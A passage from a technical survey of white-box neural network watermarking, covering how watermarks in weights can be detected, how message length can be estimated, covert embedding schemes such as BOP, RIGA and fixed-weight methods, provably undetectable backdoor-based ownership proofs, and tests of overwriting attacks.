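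The problem grows when the tester does not know which layer is the host and has to examine them all. The following figures assume that every layer has as many weights as this one and equally heavy tails.

| Layers tested | Chance of at least one false alarm if a 2.6% rise counts as a watermark | Rise required to keep that chance at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| 12 | 18% | 3.8% |
| 100 | 81% | 4.5% |

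In FFDNet, which has 12 convolutional layers, a tester who required a rise of 3.8% would find a watermark of this strength only about one time in six.

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the tester knows the unmarked variance of each layer exactly. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González suggest that if the owner has marked only one layer, a tester could infer its expected distribution from the network's other layers, though these may reveal the shape but not the width. Kuribayashi, Yasui and Malik (2023), in *White Box Watermarking for Convolution Layers in Fine-Tuning Model*, plotted the weights of three image classifiers and found that the variance falls with depth. The classifiers' layers were also close to bell-shaped, unlike the heavy-tailed FFDNet layer, so a tester cannot reliably infer even the shape from another network.

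In some schemes, the watermark occupies only part of a layer, so the remaining weights can serve as a reference. *Robust and Large-Payload DNN Watermarking via Fixed, Distribution-Optimized, Weights* (2022) makes this comparison for its own scheme. In two layers of a traffic-sign classifier, the marked weights had variances of 6.35 × 10^−4 and 6.88 × 10^−4, against 6.20 × 10^−4 and 6.87 × 10^−4 for the other weights. The divergences between the two groups were 0.066, 0.018 and 0.090 in the three layers examined. Only someone who knows which weights carry the watermark can make this comparison. The method of Uchida and colleagues leaves no unmarked weights in the host layer, since the key acts on every filter average.

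Sampling error hardly matters for the filter averages. The FFDNet layer has only 864 of them, which gives their variance a standard error of about 5%, but the watermark roughly tripled that variance. The remaining uncertainty is how similar the filters were before embedding.

The owner, however, can train the same network several times without the watermark. If the marked network's filter averages vary no more than those of the unmarked runs, this particular test will not reveal the watermark. Checking only the histogram of individual weights, as was done in 2017, is not enough.

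### Training a classifier to recognise watermarks

A tester without a reference can train networks for comparison. In a property inference attack, the tester trains a classifier on many marked and unmarked networks to tell the two kinds apart. Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*, trained ten marked and ten unmarked image classifiers to try this attack on black-box watermarks. The detector's input was the activations of the last convolutional layer, which are the values its neurons take when the network processes ordinary test images. Resampling these activations gave them 2,000 training examples, but all of them came from only 20 networks.

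Their comparison networks were trained on a different dataset from the suspect network. For example, they trained the detector on CIFAR-10 networks and tested it on networks for ten classes of CIFAR-100, a related set of pictures. The detector's accuracy averaged 74% and ranged from 60% to 87% across the individual combinations. These results do not support the claim in the paper's introduction that the attack "fully distinguishes" marked from unmarked networks.

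Wang and Kerschbaum tested their detector on white-box watermarks under much better conditions. For each of three schemes, they trained 1,024 marked and 1,024 unmarked networks, plus 100 of each for testing. The schemes were the method of Uchida and colleagues, Wang and Kerschbaum's own RIGA, and DeepSigns, which hides the bits in a layer's activations on secret inputs instead of in the weights. In the main experiment, the networks recognised handwritten digits and carried 256 bits in a fully connected layer.

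Wang and Kerschbaum report that the detector's accuracy rose above 95% for all three schemes within about ten passes through its training data. But in the same passage they give above 90% for DeepSigns, which changed the weights least and was the hardest to detect, so 90% is the safer figure for that scheme. They report similar results for a face classifier and a text classifier. Accuracy fell sharply on networks they had trained to hide their watermarks.

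The tester in this experiment knew the training data, the exact architecture, the host layer and, for DeepSigns, the secret inputs. Wang and Kerschbaum call this assumption "overly strong" and chose it as a worst case. An owner can treat the result as a warning, because a watermark that fails such a test has a statistical trace that somebody could find, but the test does not show that an ordinary outsider would find it. Wang and Kerschbaum also report using Adam, so the detector may have learned the strong trace that Adam leaves, and the result is weaker evidence about networks trained with SGD.

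Overall accuracy is also not enough to judge how reliable a positive result is. With 200 test networks, an accuracy of 95% has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. The false-alarm rate matters more, but Wang and Kerschbaum do not report it separately. Even if the test had flagged none of the 100 unmarked networks, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%.

Suppose the detector is right 95% of the time on both marked and unmarked networks, and one network in a hundred carries a watermark. Then about five out of six of its alarms would be false. If the tester also had to search 12 layers, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, almost half of all unmarked networks would trigger at least one alarm. The reported accuracy is therefore good enough to judge whether a network is marked when both answers are equally likely, but not to search a large collection of networks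 for watermarks.

Computing power is another limit. Training 2,048 small digit classifiers takes little of it, but repeating the training of a large model that many times would take a great deal. A thief with that much computing power and the original training data would have little reason to steal the model. The tester could instead fine-tune one public model many times, with and without a watermark. This would take far less computing power, but the copies would share most of their weights, and the detector might learn peculiarities of that model that do not occur in others. Experiments by Shafieinejad and colleagues show how much accuracy a detector can lose under more realistic conditions, although they concern a different kind of watermark.

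### Testing with the key

With a random key, the owner can test for the watermark just by counting matching bits, however wide the weight distribution is. The test doesn't require comparison networks or a known variance.

Kuribayashi and colleagues designed a detector that lets the key-holder check whether a watermark is present before reading the message. The key selects individual weights in the host layer, and the owner encodes the message in their sizes with a constant weight code, in which every codeword has the same number of ones. In one of their settings, a 256-bit message becomes a 3,307-symbol codeword with 32 ones. The absolute value of the weight must be at least T₁ for a one and at most T₀ for a zero. They set T₀ to half of T₁ and choose T₁ so that about 1% of the layer's weights exceed it. The owner adjusts the selected weights to meet these limits and freezes them while the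 rest of the network trains, without using an embedding regularizer.

A marked set of weights therefore has a gap. None of the 3,307 selected weights has an absolute value between T₀ and T₁. The detector works as follows:

1. Use the key to select the 3,307 weights and sort them by absolute value.
2. Take the 32nd largest value as T₁ and half of it as T₀.
3. For every weight inside the gap, calculate the squared distance from T₀, and average these squares.

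The average was zero in all the marked networks that Kuribayashi and colleagues tested. If an unmarked layer's weights follow a bell curve, about 19% of them, or 615 of the 3,307 selected, lie in the gap. If the tails are as heavy as those of the FFDNet layer, roughly 180 still do. The probability that so many weights all miss the gap by chance is practically zero.

An evaluator should check the published decision rule before using it. The rule reports a watermark if the average exceeds a threshold, but a marked network gives zero, so the rule should be reversed. The expected value for unmarked networks is also inconsistent with the statistic. The detector averages only over the weights in the gap, while the formula integrates over the gap without dividing by the share of weights there. For bell-shaped weights, this makes the theoretical value about five times too small. Kuribayashi and colleagues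 do not report a false-alarm rate, which would show how a particular threshold performs.

Heavy pruning can also mislead the detector. If someone sets the smallest 99% of an unmarked layer's weights to zero, only about 33 of the 3,307 selected weights remain nonzero. The detector uses the 32nd largest to define T₁, so almost nothing remains in the gap and the average is close to zero, as it would be in a marked layer. Kuribayashi and colleagues report that the codewords in their marked networks were still readable after 99% pruning, so at such rates the owner should rely on the message, not the gap.

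The gap is hard to see without the key, but the embedding rule leaves another trace. When a weight should encode a zero but is too large, the rule sets it to exactly T₀ or −T₀. If the weights have a bell-shaped distribution, this happens to about 640 of the selected weights. If they stay frozen, they all have exactly the same absolute value in the published layer. Ordinary training rarely gives more than a few weights the same 32-bit value, so an outsider could find the host layer by counting repeated values. This would not work if those weights were trained further, or if the owner had stored the network in low precision, where repeated values are normal.

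The owner can avoid the repeated values by replacing each weight that is too large with a random value below T₀. This leaves a slight shortage of weights in the gap, which is easier to detect in smaller layers. In the largest convolutional layers of VGG16, one of the networks tested, about 615 out of 439,000 weights would be missing from the gap, which is roughly one standard error. In a layer with 36,864 weights, 615 out of about 6,900 would be missing, or eight standard errors, and an outsider who knew the layer's normal distribution would notice.

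## Estimating how many bits were embedded

The weights of a watermarked network can reveal the length of the embedded message as well as its presence. According to Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González, *Attacks on Digital Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that the standard deviation of the weights grows with the number of embedded bits. The paper derives the message length from this relationship, then uses that length to overwrite the watermark.

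The finding fits the formula for orthogonal keys and plain gradient descent, in which the added variance is proportional to T. The same is true of a random key at the start of a run, because each entry of s, the sum of the key's rows, is then a sum of T independent numbers. It is harder to say how accurately an outsider can estimate T from the variance.

### What the length is worth

An attacker who wants to overwrite a watermark has to decide how many bits the new one should have. *Robust and Undetectable White-Box Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (Wang and Kerschbaum, 2019), an early version of *RIGA*, describes an attacker who draws a random key with the same dimensions as the owner's. The attacker can read the key's number of columns, M, from the architecture, but not its number of rows, which is the message length.

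The size of the second watermark matters a great deal. *Performance Comparison of Contemporary DNN Watermarking Techniques* (2018) reports the owner's bit error rate after attacks of different lengths on a wide residual network:

| Attacker's message length | Owner's bit error rate |
|---|---|
| M | 30.9% |
| 2M | 41.0% |
| 3M | 51.1% |
| 4M | 52.7% |

Overwriting with a message of 3M bits leaves nothing of the owner's watermark. Because this length depends on M and not on the owner's T, an attacker could choose it without estimating anything. However, a message that long cannot be embedded without many errors. In their survey, Li and colleagues list a bit error rate of 26% for 4,096 bits in a layer with M = 1,152, about 3.6M. Those errors don't matter to an attacker who only wants to destroy the watermark, but one who also wants to claim the model needs a readable message, which limits its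 length to below about 2M.

The length also limits the owner's evidence. A buyer who infers a length of 64 bits knows that the owner cannot meet a threshold of 2^−128, but learns nothing about the key or the message.

### Using the variance formula

The formula for the added variance, which holds for orthogonal keys and SGD, can be solved for the message length:

T ≈ 4·L·N·(V − V₀) / (λkμ)²

V is the variance of the host layer's weights and V₀ is their variance before embedding. The number of filters L and the number of weights N are visible in any copy of the network. The embedding strength λ, the number of steps k and the learning rate μ are training settings that an owner has no reason to publish. Measuring V₀ requires the network from before embedding, which the outsider normally doesn't have.

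With the true settings of the FFDNet run, each bit adds about 1.2 × 10^−7 to the variance. The measured increase was about 3% smaller than predicted, so the estimator gives 248 bits instead of 256. An outsider's estimate would be much less accurate, because the 1.2% sampling error in the variance of such a heavy-tailed layer corresponds to about 115 bits. The training settings are also squared in the calculation, so guessing 50,000 steps instead of the actual 98,510 would make the estimate almost four times too large.

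Using filter averages reduces the first of these errors, because their variance before embedding is about 80 times smaller than that of individual weights. The two earlier estimates of this baseline in the FFDNet layer differ by the equivalent of only 19 bits. The error from unknown training settings remains.

### Estimating without the training settings

An outsider can avoid λ, k and μ by considering how far embedding moved the projections instead of how the owner moved them. Let R be the factor by which the variance of the filter average grew. Let c be the average distance that a projection moved towards its correct side, measured in standard deviations of the projections before embedding. Then R = 1 + c²·T/M, and so

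T ≈ M·(R − 1) / c²

The following estimates come from calculations on the FFDNet figures, with M = 864, not from an attack. R is 3.55 if the filters were uncorrelated and 3.15 with the estimated baseline.

| Assumed c | Estimated T if R = 3.55 | Estimated T if R = 3.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 551 | 464 |
| 2.7 | 302 | 255 |
| 2.95 | 253 | 213 |
| 4 | 138 | 116 |

The run's actual settings correspond to c = 2.95 for the first baseline and c = 2.7 for the second. The resulting estimates of 253 and 255 bits show only that the arithmetic is consistent, since both values of R come from a formula that already contains T = 256. An outsider would have to guess c, and the other rows show that the estimate changes by a factor of four between c = 2 and c = 4.

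This uncertainty is inherent because the variance depends only on c²T. A 64-bit message produces the same variance as a 256-bit message if its projections move twice as far.

The outsider can narrow down c by guessing when the owner stopped the run. If it ended as soon as every bit was readable, c is close to the largest of T random draws from a standard normal distribution, which is typically 2.6 for 128 bits, 2.8 for 256 and 3.0 for 512. Solving for T with these values gives about 274 bits for R = 3.55 and 238 for R = 3.15. The largest of 256 draws varies by about 0.4 between keys, which alone causes an error of roughly 28% in the estimate. If the outsider knows the baseline and can assume that the length is a power of two, rounding to the nearest one would still give 256 about nine times out of ten.

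Owners have good reason to train for longer, however, because barely readable bits are fragile. In Uchida and colleagues' 2017 network, c was at least 3.8 (7.65 divided by an unmarked standard deviation of about 2), so an outsider who assumed c was 2.8 would overestimate the watermark's length by a factor of almost two.

Long training with a random key can also make the estimate too high, by a factor of up to M/(M − T). Because the key's rows overlap, bringing all projections to the same level takes larger weights than the formula assumes. For 256 bits in a layer with M = 576, the estimate could be as high as 461 bits even if the outsider knew c exactly.

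An estimate far above 2M suggests that something is wrong, because a sign-based watermark of that length would contain errors. In the survey by Li and colleagues, the longest error-free message for this method is about 1.8M in each of the three layers.

Adam produces estimates of this kind because T affects the distance kμ that it moves the weights only by changing the length of the run. In the FFDNet run with λ = 10, the variance of the filter average would have grown about 230-fold if every weight had moved the full distance. With c = 2.8, the estimator returns about 25,000 bits for a 256-bit message, more than 14 times 2M.

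### Calibrating on networks with known messages

An attacker can replace some of these assumptions with measurements by embedding messages of several known lengths, such as 64, 128, 256 and 512 bits, in comparable networks, measuring the variance of the filter averages in each, and fitting a curve of variance against length. The estimate is the length at which the curve reaches the suspect network's variance. In theory, the curve is a straight line when training settings are fixed and runs are short. If each run stops as soon as the message reads correctly, the line bends slightly upwards because c grows slowly with T.

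Training five networks at each of four watermark lengths, plus five unmarked ones, takes 25 runs, far fewer than the 500 unmarked networks that Wang and Kerschbaum trained for each of their benchmarks.

The unmarked networks are needed to show how similar the filters are without a watermark. If the 96 filters in an unmarked layer with M = 864 had an average correlation of 0.05, an outsider who ignored this correlation and assumed c = 2.8 would estimate that the layer contained a message of about 520 bits.

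Calibration still fails if the comparison networks differ from the suspect network in ways the attacker can't see. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, is one such setting. Uchida and colleagues used a weight decay of 5 × 10^−4 with a momentum of 0.9 and an initial learning rate of 0.1. With these values, an early push on the weights loses half its effect within two passes through the data. The final variance then depends on the balance between pushing and shrinking, so a curve from short runs without weight decay would not apply. The optimizer matters at least as much. A curve fitted to SGD networks is useless for a network marked with Adam, although the attacker may notice the mismatch from the two spikes.

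If the host layer is unknown, the attacker needs a separate curve for every layer, because layers differ in M, in number of filters and in unmarked variance. Small estimates are then unreliable, since with c = 2.8, a 10% error in the unmarked variance looks like 11 embedded bits in a layer with M = 864 and 29 bits in a layer with M = 2,304.

Two licensees who compare their copies may not need comparison networks if the owner fine-tuned the same base network for both, with a different random message for each. Subtracting one copy's filter averages from the other's cancels the original weights, and the variance of the difference is twice the variance that embedding added to each copy. The licensees can subtract half the variance of the difference from the variance of one copy to get the unmarked variance, and then calculate R. This works only if the fine-tuning moved the weights little apart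 from the watermark, and c remains unknown.

The comparison is also misleading if the messages resemble each other. DeepMarks, a scheme in the survey by Li and colleagues, gives licensees codewords that help the owner identify groups who mix their copies. One such code has 31 codewords of 31 bits, each with six zeros, and any two differ in exactly 10 positions. If two copies use the same key, the difference between them therefore has the variance expected for random messages of only 20 bits.

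### Changing how the key is drawn

In *Model and Data Watermarking*, Goldblum remarks that the 2019 attack seems to depend on assumptions about the distribution of the key, and that relaxing them could make it fail, but gives no example or test. How strong this objection is depends on which property of the key the owner changes.

The scale of the key's entries affects the estimate only when an outsider relies on the training settings. Applying the formula for orthogonal keys to a random key, whose entries are much larger, would overestimate the length by a factor of about M, or 864 in the FFDNet layer. The estimator that uses R and c avoids this error because c is relative to the projections before embedding, so the scale cancels out.

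The shape of the distribution hardly matters either. If an owner drew entries of +1 and −1 instead of values from a bell curve, the rows would have nearly the same lengths and overlaps. The same formula for R also holds for a direct key if each bit has its own position, although the key's histogram looks very different.

Changing the rule for reading the bits has a much larger effect. ST-DM, another scheme that Li and colleagues describe, divides the number line into narrow intervals that alternate between 0 and 1, and reads each bit from the interval containing its projection. With the survey's settings, the intervals are about 0.31 wide, so no projection needs to move further than that to reach the middle of a correct interval. This is small compared with the standard deviation of about 2 for the 2017 network's unmarked projections. If training moved each projection only to the nearest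 correct interval, an outsider who assumed c = 2.8 would estimate that a 256-bit message contained less than one bit.

An owner who keeps the usual reading rule can still disguise the length by making the rows overlap on purpose. Suppose the owner reverses the sign of every row that encodes a 0, so that all projections should be positive, and chooses the rows so that the cosine between any two of them is ρ. A single movement in their shared direction then raises all projections at once. The estimator returns

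T / (1 + (T − 1)·ρ)

which is about 19 bits for a 256-bit message with ρ = 0.05. Goldblum's objection is therefore correct for this kind of key.

The disguise weakens the owner's evidence because the bits read from an unmarked network are no longer independent. If the network's averaged weights happen to point partly along the direction the key's rows share, many bits match at once. With ρ = 0.05, an unmarked network matches at least 226 of 256 bits with a probability of roughly one in a million, compared with 2^−126 for independent rows. A judge can detect this by computing the overlaps between the key's rows, and should not apply the binomial formula to such a key.

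## Embedding without a visible trace

Adam's equal steps produce the spikes in a marked layer's histogram, while the wider spread of its filter averages depends on how far the projections have to move. An owner can therefore remove one trace without removing the other, and a method that makes the histogram look normal may leave the filter averages as conspicuous as before.

### Gradient descent with an orthogonal key

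The simplest remedy is to embed the watermark with SGD and an orthogonal key, which the owner can compute from a random key by singular value decomposition. In FFDNet, this combination raised the divergence only from 0.0177 to 0.0238 and lowered picture quality by 0.1 decibels.

It also took 98,510 steps, compared with 42,780 for SGD with a random key. The size of the trace does not depend on λ, so a λ ten times larger should hide the watermark equally well and cut the run to about 10,000 steps. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González tried only one value of λ with this key and optimizer, so it is unclear how well the network would perform its task after a shorter run with a larger λ.

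Orthogonal keys also limit the message to M bits, or 864 in this layer, because M-dimensional space has at most M mutually perpendicular directions. The binomial formula for chance matches still applies if the owner gives each row a random sign, because every pattern of matches in an unmarked network is then equally likely.

### Running Adam on rotated weights

Owners who want to keep Adam can use block-orthonormal projections (BOP), the method that Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González propose. It lets Adam take its equal steps on mixtures of weights instead of the weights themselves. The mixing uses a secret square matrix U that is orthonormal, which means that it rotates a list of numbers without changing its length. In the FFDNet layer, each training step goes as follows:

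1. Compute the gradient g of the whole loss for the layer's 82,944 weights, as in ordinary training.
2. Cut the weights and the gradient into 12 blocks of 6,912 values and multiply every block by U, which gives the rotated weights y = U·w and their gradient U·g.
3. Apply Adam's update to y, with running averages that also belong to the rotated values.
4. Rotate the result back with w = Uᵀ·y, where Uᵀ is U with rows and columns exchanged.

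Dividing the layer into 12 blocks keeps the computation manageable, because all the blocks share the matrix U, which has 48 million entries. Rotating the entire layer at once would need a matrix with 6.9 billion entries.

For example, if Adam moves two rotated values up by μ each and the rotation is by 30 degrees, rotating back gives the two weights steps of 1.37μ and 0.37μ. These steps have the same combined length as before but are no longer equal. In a block of 6,912 values, each weight's step is a sum of thousands of small positive and negative contributions, so the steps follow a bell curve and the spikes disappear.

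| Key and embedding strength | Steps with Adam | Divergence with Adam | Steps with BOP | Divergence with BOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, λ = 0.05 | 43,590 | 0.1149 | 40,880 | 0.0463 |
| Random, λ = 1 | 32,140 | 0.2779 | 14,840 | 0.0443 |
| Orthogonal, λ = 0.5 | 27,110 | 0.0281 | 33,180 | 0.0227 |
| Orthogonal, λ = 10 | 57,230 | 0.8118 | 7,150 | 0.0253 |

At λ = 10 the divergence falls from 0.81 to 0.025, close to the SGD result, and the picture quality stays within 0.05 decibels of the unmarked network's. In the top row, the two runs have similar lengths, so the improvement comes from the change in shape. In the bottom row, the run is also one-eighth as long, which limits a weight's typical shift to kμ = 0.007.

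Rotation shortens the run because it makes the projections rise at nearly the same rate. Under ordinary Adam, the rates vary widely (1.47 per unit of distance on average, with a standard deviation of 0.60), and a few projections start out in the wrong direction. Rotation keeps the average rate but spreads the irregularities over all 96 filters, where averaging cancels most of them. By a rough calculation, the remaining standard deviation is about 0.1. The projections need to rise by about 0.0107 for the last bit to become readable, which should take 0.0107 / (1.47 × 10^−6), or about 7,300 steps. The experiment took 7,150. Rotation speeds up weaker embedding less, probably because the task's gradient then has more influence on Adam's steps.

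The same calculation shows that BOP doesn't hide the watermark in the filter averages. The projections have to move as far as they do under SGD, and BOP adds 3.3 × 10^−5 to the variance of the averages, against 3.1 × 10^−5 for SGD. This would more than triple the variance from its estimated baseline. The published divergences cover only individual weights, so they don't measure this increase.

Hiding the host layer also matters for robustness. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González argue that an attacker who can't find it has to damage every layer. When they deleted 82% of the host layer's weights, 2% of the watermark's bits flipped and the denoiser still scored around 25 decibels. Deleting the same share in all layers lowered the score to below 18 decibels. An attacker who located the host layer through its filter averages would avoid that extra damage.

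### Training against a detector

Wang and Kerschbaum take a more direct approach in RIGA by adding a penalty for looking marked. The loss has two terms besides the ordinary one:

E = E₀ + λ₁·E_wm + λ₂·E_det

E_wm is the embedding regularizer, but RIGA extracts the message with a small neural network instead of a key matrix. E_det is the covertness penalty, −log D(w), where D is the output of a detector network. D(w) is close to 1 if the weights look unmarked and close to 0 if they look marked, so a score of 0.1 gives a penalty of 2.3 and a score of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69. In the experiments, λ₁ was 0.01 and λ₂ was 0.1.

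The detector learns at the same time. In alternation with the marked network, it trains to maximise

log D(w_unmarked) + log(1 − D(w))

and so becomes better at telling the two kinds apart, which in turn changes the penalty. This is the principle of a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces samples and another tries to recognise them as fake. Training should end when the detector gives marked and unmarked weights nearly the same score and the marked network does its task well. As printed, the algorithm stops as soon as either condition holds, so an owner who implements it should require both.

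Wang and Kerschbaum trained 500 networks for each benchmark to get examples of unmarked weights. The owner of a large model can't train it 500 times, and the detector would learn little from a few networks about how much unmarked layers normally vary. The loss in accuracy is a smaller drawback. Average accuracy fell from 97.92% to 97.8% on digits and from 83.89% to 83.33% on product reviews, and rose slightly on faces.

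In the main experiment, hiding reduced the accuracy of the property inference attack from above 95% to rarely above 60%. DeepSigns and the method of Uchida and colleagues also became much harder to detect when combined with the hiding step. For each scheme, with and without hiding, Wang and Kerschbaum trained a new detector on over 2,000 networks instead of reusing the one that the networks had learned to fool, so the new detector could learn what hidden watermarks have in common. For the face classifier, the detector received the filter averages, where BOP leaves its trace.

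Even so, 60% accuracy, or 120 correct answers on 200 test networks, is unlikely to be chance. Guessing does that well only about three times in a thousand. If the accuracy was stable and not just the peak of a long training run, some trace remained. An outsider could do little with it, because a positive result from such a detector raises the odds that a network is watermarked by a factor of only 1.5.

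The larger gap is that Wang and Kerschbaum describe only one detector design, a three-layer fully connected network, for both hiding and testing. The hiding detector receives sorted weights, so if the sorting covers the whole layer, its input shows only their distribution. A detector that kept the weights in their original order might find regularities between positions, and one that also read the neighbouring layers might find how they had adjusted to the host layer. The hiding penalty does not discourage either kind of regularity.

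The claim in RIGA that the technique "provably" increases covertness is also too strong. The argument relies on the earth mover's distance, which measures the work needed to turn one distribution into another. A detector can approximate this distance using the plain difference between its scores for marked and unmarked weights. RIGA's training rules use logarithms of the scores, so they optimize a different objective, and the evidence for covertness comes from the experiment.

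### Weights fixed before training

In *Robust DNN Watermarking via Fixed Embedding Weights with Optimized Distribution* (also circulated as *Robust and Large-Payload DNN Watermarking via Fixed, Distribution-Optimized, Weights*), Tondi, Costanzo and Barni (2022) drop the embedding regularizer. For a message of T bits, the key selects S·T weight positions, S for each bit, and assigns each position a random number x. The owner sets the weight to x if the bit is 1 and to −x if it is 0, then keeps these weights frozen while training the rest. To read a bit, the owner multiplies its S weights by their x values and takes the sign of the sum. If the weights have not changed since training, this sum equals the sum of the squares of x for a 1 and its negative for a 0, so there are no errors.

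Covertness depends on the distribution of x. In the networks that Tondi and colleagues tested, the ordinary weights roughly followed a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and sides that fall off exponentially. Let a be its width, which is also the average absolute value of the weights. The owner wants the marked weights to have a large average absolute value γ, because small weights change sign easily. For any symmetric distribution f with this average, the divergence from the ordinary weights is

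D = −h(f) + ln(2a) + γ/a

where h(f) is the entropy of f, a measure of how spread out and unpredictable it is. The last two terms do not depend on the shape of f, so the smallest divergence belongs to the distribution with the highest entropy. That is again a Laplace distribution, with width γ. Its entropy is 1 + ln(2γ), which leaves

D = C − 1 − ln C, with C = γ/a

The divergence is zero at C = 1, 0.095 at C = 1.5 and 0.31 at C = 2, the range that Tondi and colleagues used. The distributions of marked and unmarked weights can match exactly only if the marked weights are no larger than the others, so an owner who wants a watermark to be both hidden and robust has to spread each bit over more weights.

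The frozen weights that carry the message take up space in the network. In a detector of computer-generated faces, a 256-bit message stored with one weight per bit had a bit error rate of 16.8% after the detector was retrained on pictures of cats and horses. With 18 weights per bit in two layers, there were no bit errors. But when the message grew to 1,024 bits at 18 weights per bit, the frozen weights filled 70% of two of the four host layers, and the test error rose from 0.55% to 4.4%. The test error stayed at or below 1.3% in most smaller settings.

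A matching histogram also doesn't hide that some weights were frozen. Training pushes an ordinary weight to a point where the loss gradient roughly balances any weight decay, but a frozen weight can be far from such a point. Someone with training data could compute the gradients and look for weights that are far from balance. Two checkpoints from the same training run would make detection easier, because the frozen weights would have identical values in both. Tondi and colleagues do not study attackers who analyse how individual weights affect the output, leaving them to future work.

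### Moving the projections less

The trace in the filter averages exists because a bit with the wrong sign has to cross zero and move some way beyond it. Li, Tondi and Barni (2020), in *Spread-Transform Dither Modulation Watermarking of Deep Neural Network*, shorten that journey. They keep the random key and the filter averages but replace the sigmoid in the embedding regularizer with

θ(p) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α·sin(βp)))

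where p is the projection. The bit is 1 wherever the sine is positive, which produces the scheme's alternating bands for 1 and 0. Each is π/β wide, or 0.31 with the chosen setting of α = β = 10. A projection of −8 reads as 1, and to make it a 0, training only has to move it to just above −7.85.

In a network like the one from 2017, embedding 256 bits would raise the variance of the filter averages by less than 1% if each projection moved to the middle of the nearest correct band. With 576 averages, the sampling error of that variance is about 6%, so a test of the variance would not detect the watermark. Li and colleagues do not report how far the weights moved. They set requirements for accuracy, robustness, error-free reading and message length, but not for covertness.

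The scheme stored 1,200 bits without error in a layer with M = 576, where the sign rule misread 15.7% of them. Sign-based reading is limited to about 2M bits, but that limit does not apply when each bit has many acceptable bands. With 1,024 bits in the same layer, the test error was 7.63%, compared with 8.90% for the sign rule and 8.73% for the unmarked network. The band width needs tuning. The bit error rate was 4.7% at β = 1 and 48% at β = 30, where the bands were too narrow for training to move the projections into them.

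Narrow bands also make the bits fragile. Even in the middle of its band, a projection is only 0.16 from an error, while projections in the 2017 network averaged at least 7.65 from zero. Li and colleagues still found no errors after 20 further passes through the original training data. But when Tondi and colleagues repeated the comparison in DenseNet-40, another image classifier, neither scheme survived fine-tuning reliably. After retraining on a different task, the bit error rate was about 50% for dither modulation and above 17% for the method of Uchida and colleagues.

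### Hiding from every possible test

A watermark can be obvious even if it leaves the histogram of the weights unchanged. Suppose an owner only rearranges the 82,944 weights of the FFDNet layer, putting the 96 largest in the first position across the filters, the next 96 in the second, and so on. The averages across the filters at each position then vary almost as much as the individual weights. If the filters were uncorrelated before, the variance of these averages has grown by a factor of almost 96. Each test measures only some features of the weights, so a proof of undetectability has to cover all features at once.

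Most recent weight watermarks do not attempt such a proof. *LineageMark* (2026), which lets successive contributors to a model each add their own watermark, does not include covertness among its four design goals. *AngelFingerprint* (2026), a watermark for an image generator, bases its claim to white-box stealth on changing only weight values and leaving the code and architecture alone. This avoids one kind of trace. *OpenMarkX* (2025) points out that a watermark in the bias of a language model's output layer is easy to locate, because many open models have no such bias. However, the weights can still have an unusual distribution even if the architecture is unchanged.

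*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) proves that its watermark is undetectable to someone who can only query the model. The watermark is a digital-signature checker that runs alongside the network, so anyone with the model's files could find it.

Research on backdoors, hidden behaviours that a model's trainer can trigger, has produced proofs that a change can be undetectable even to someone who inspects the weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) hides a change along a sparse direction, one that involves only a few of many dimensions. Its guarantee assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve sparse PCA detection, the problem of detecting such a direction, when the signal is weak enough. A tester with unlimited computing power might still detect the change.

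Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, remove that limitation for one class of networks and show how to use the result to prove ownership. The owner picks a secret list z of n values, each +1 or −1, then draws the first layer's m × n weight matrix A from the normal distribution, conditioned on A·z being extremely small. The owner keeps this matrix frozen and otherwise trains the network as usual. To prove ownership, the owner reveals z, and anyone can check that the network gives nearly the same output for z as for an all-zero input.

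The planted secret is hard to detect because a random matrix with far more columns than rows already has many such lists. Planting one changes a matrix's probability by a factor proportional to the number of lists it has, and that number varies little between matrices. Bogdanov and colleagues express the result as a total variation distance ε, the most that the probability of any test result can differ between planted and random matrices. A tester guessing between the two cases, when they are equally likely, is right with probability at most ½ + ε/2, whatever the method or computing power.

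Here ε is roughly √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With an input of n = 10,000 numbers and a first layer with m = 100 outputs, this would give ε = 0.1 and a success rate of at most 55%. The bound is nearly tight, since an efficient test can reach an advantage of about this size. Undetectability needs no cryptographic assumption, but the protection against forgery assumes that lattice problems are hard, as does much of post-quantum cryptography.

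The conditions exclude most existing models. The first layer must be a frozen random matrix that compresses its input, which rules out any model whose first layer was trained in the ordinary way. The later layers must neither shrink nor stretch differences too much, and the inputs must be integers from a limited range. The guarantee also applies only to comparisons between marked and unmarked networks of this unusual design, so if few people chose a frozen random first layer for other reasons, the layer itself would hint at a watermark.

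The scheme proves who trained the model but does not carry a T-bit message that could distinguish licensees. Its theorem covers detection and forgery but not removal, so it does not guarantee that z will still work if a thief changes A by retraining the first layer.

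## Retraining with a new key

A thief can overwrite a watermark by embedding a second one under a new key, without finding the first. Before releasing a network, its owner can try this attack on a copy.

### The overwriting test

The test takes five steps:

1. Draw a fresh random key and a random message of T' bits.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the marked network on its task, with the embedding regularizer for the new key and message added to the loss.
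3. Read the old message with the old key and record the bit error rate. Then read the new message with the new key.
4. Measure the copy's task accuracy.
5. Fine-tune another copy with the same settings but without the regularizer, and repeat the measurements as a control.

The attack succeeds if the old bits no longer match well enough to meet the owner's standard of proof while accuracy stays close to the control's. If that standard is a chance-match probability below 2^−128 for a 256-bit message, the bit error rate must exceed 11.3%. The control is necessary because fine-tuning alone can flip bits. The attacker chooses the message length, embedding strength, learning rate and training length, so the owner should vary all four and judge the watermark by the most damaging run that preserves accuracy.

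Published tests usually assume that the attacker knows which layer holds the watermark. Nagai and colleagues point out that an attacker without this knowledge could embed new watermarks in many or all layers, though this would take much more computation. Yao and colleagues also give the attacker the original training data, but allow only 100 passes through it, because a thief with ample computing power could train a new model instead of stealing one.

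### How a new key disturbs the old bits

Suppose that every old projection lies a distance s from zero on its correct side, and that the attacker brings every new projection to a distance s' on the side that the new message requires. These distances are the old and new margins. (In an earlier formula, s stood for the sum of the key's rows. Here it is a single number.)

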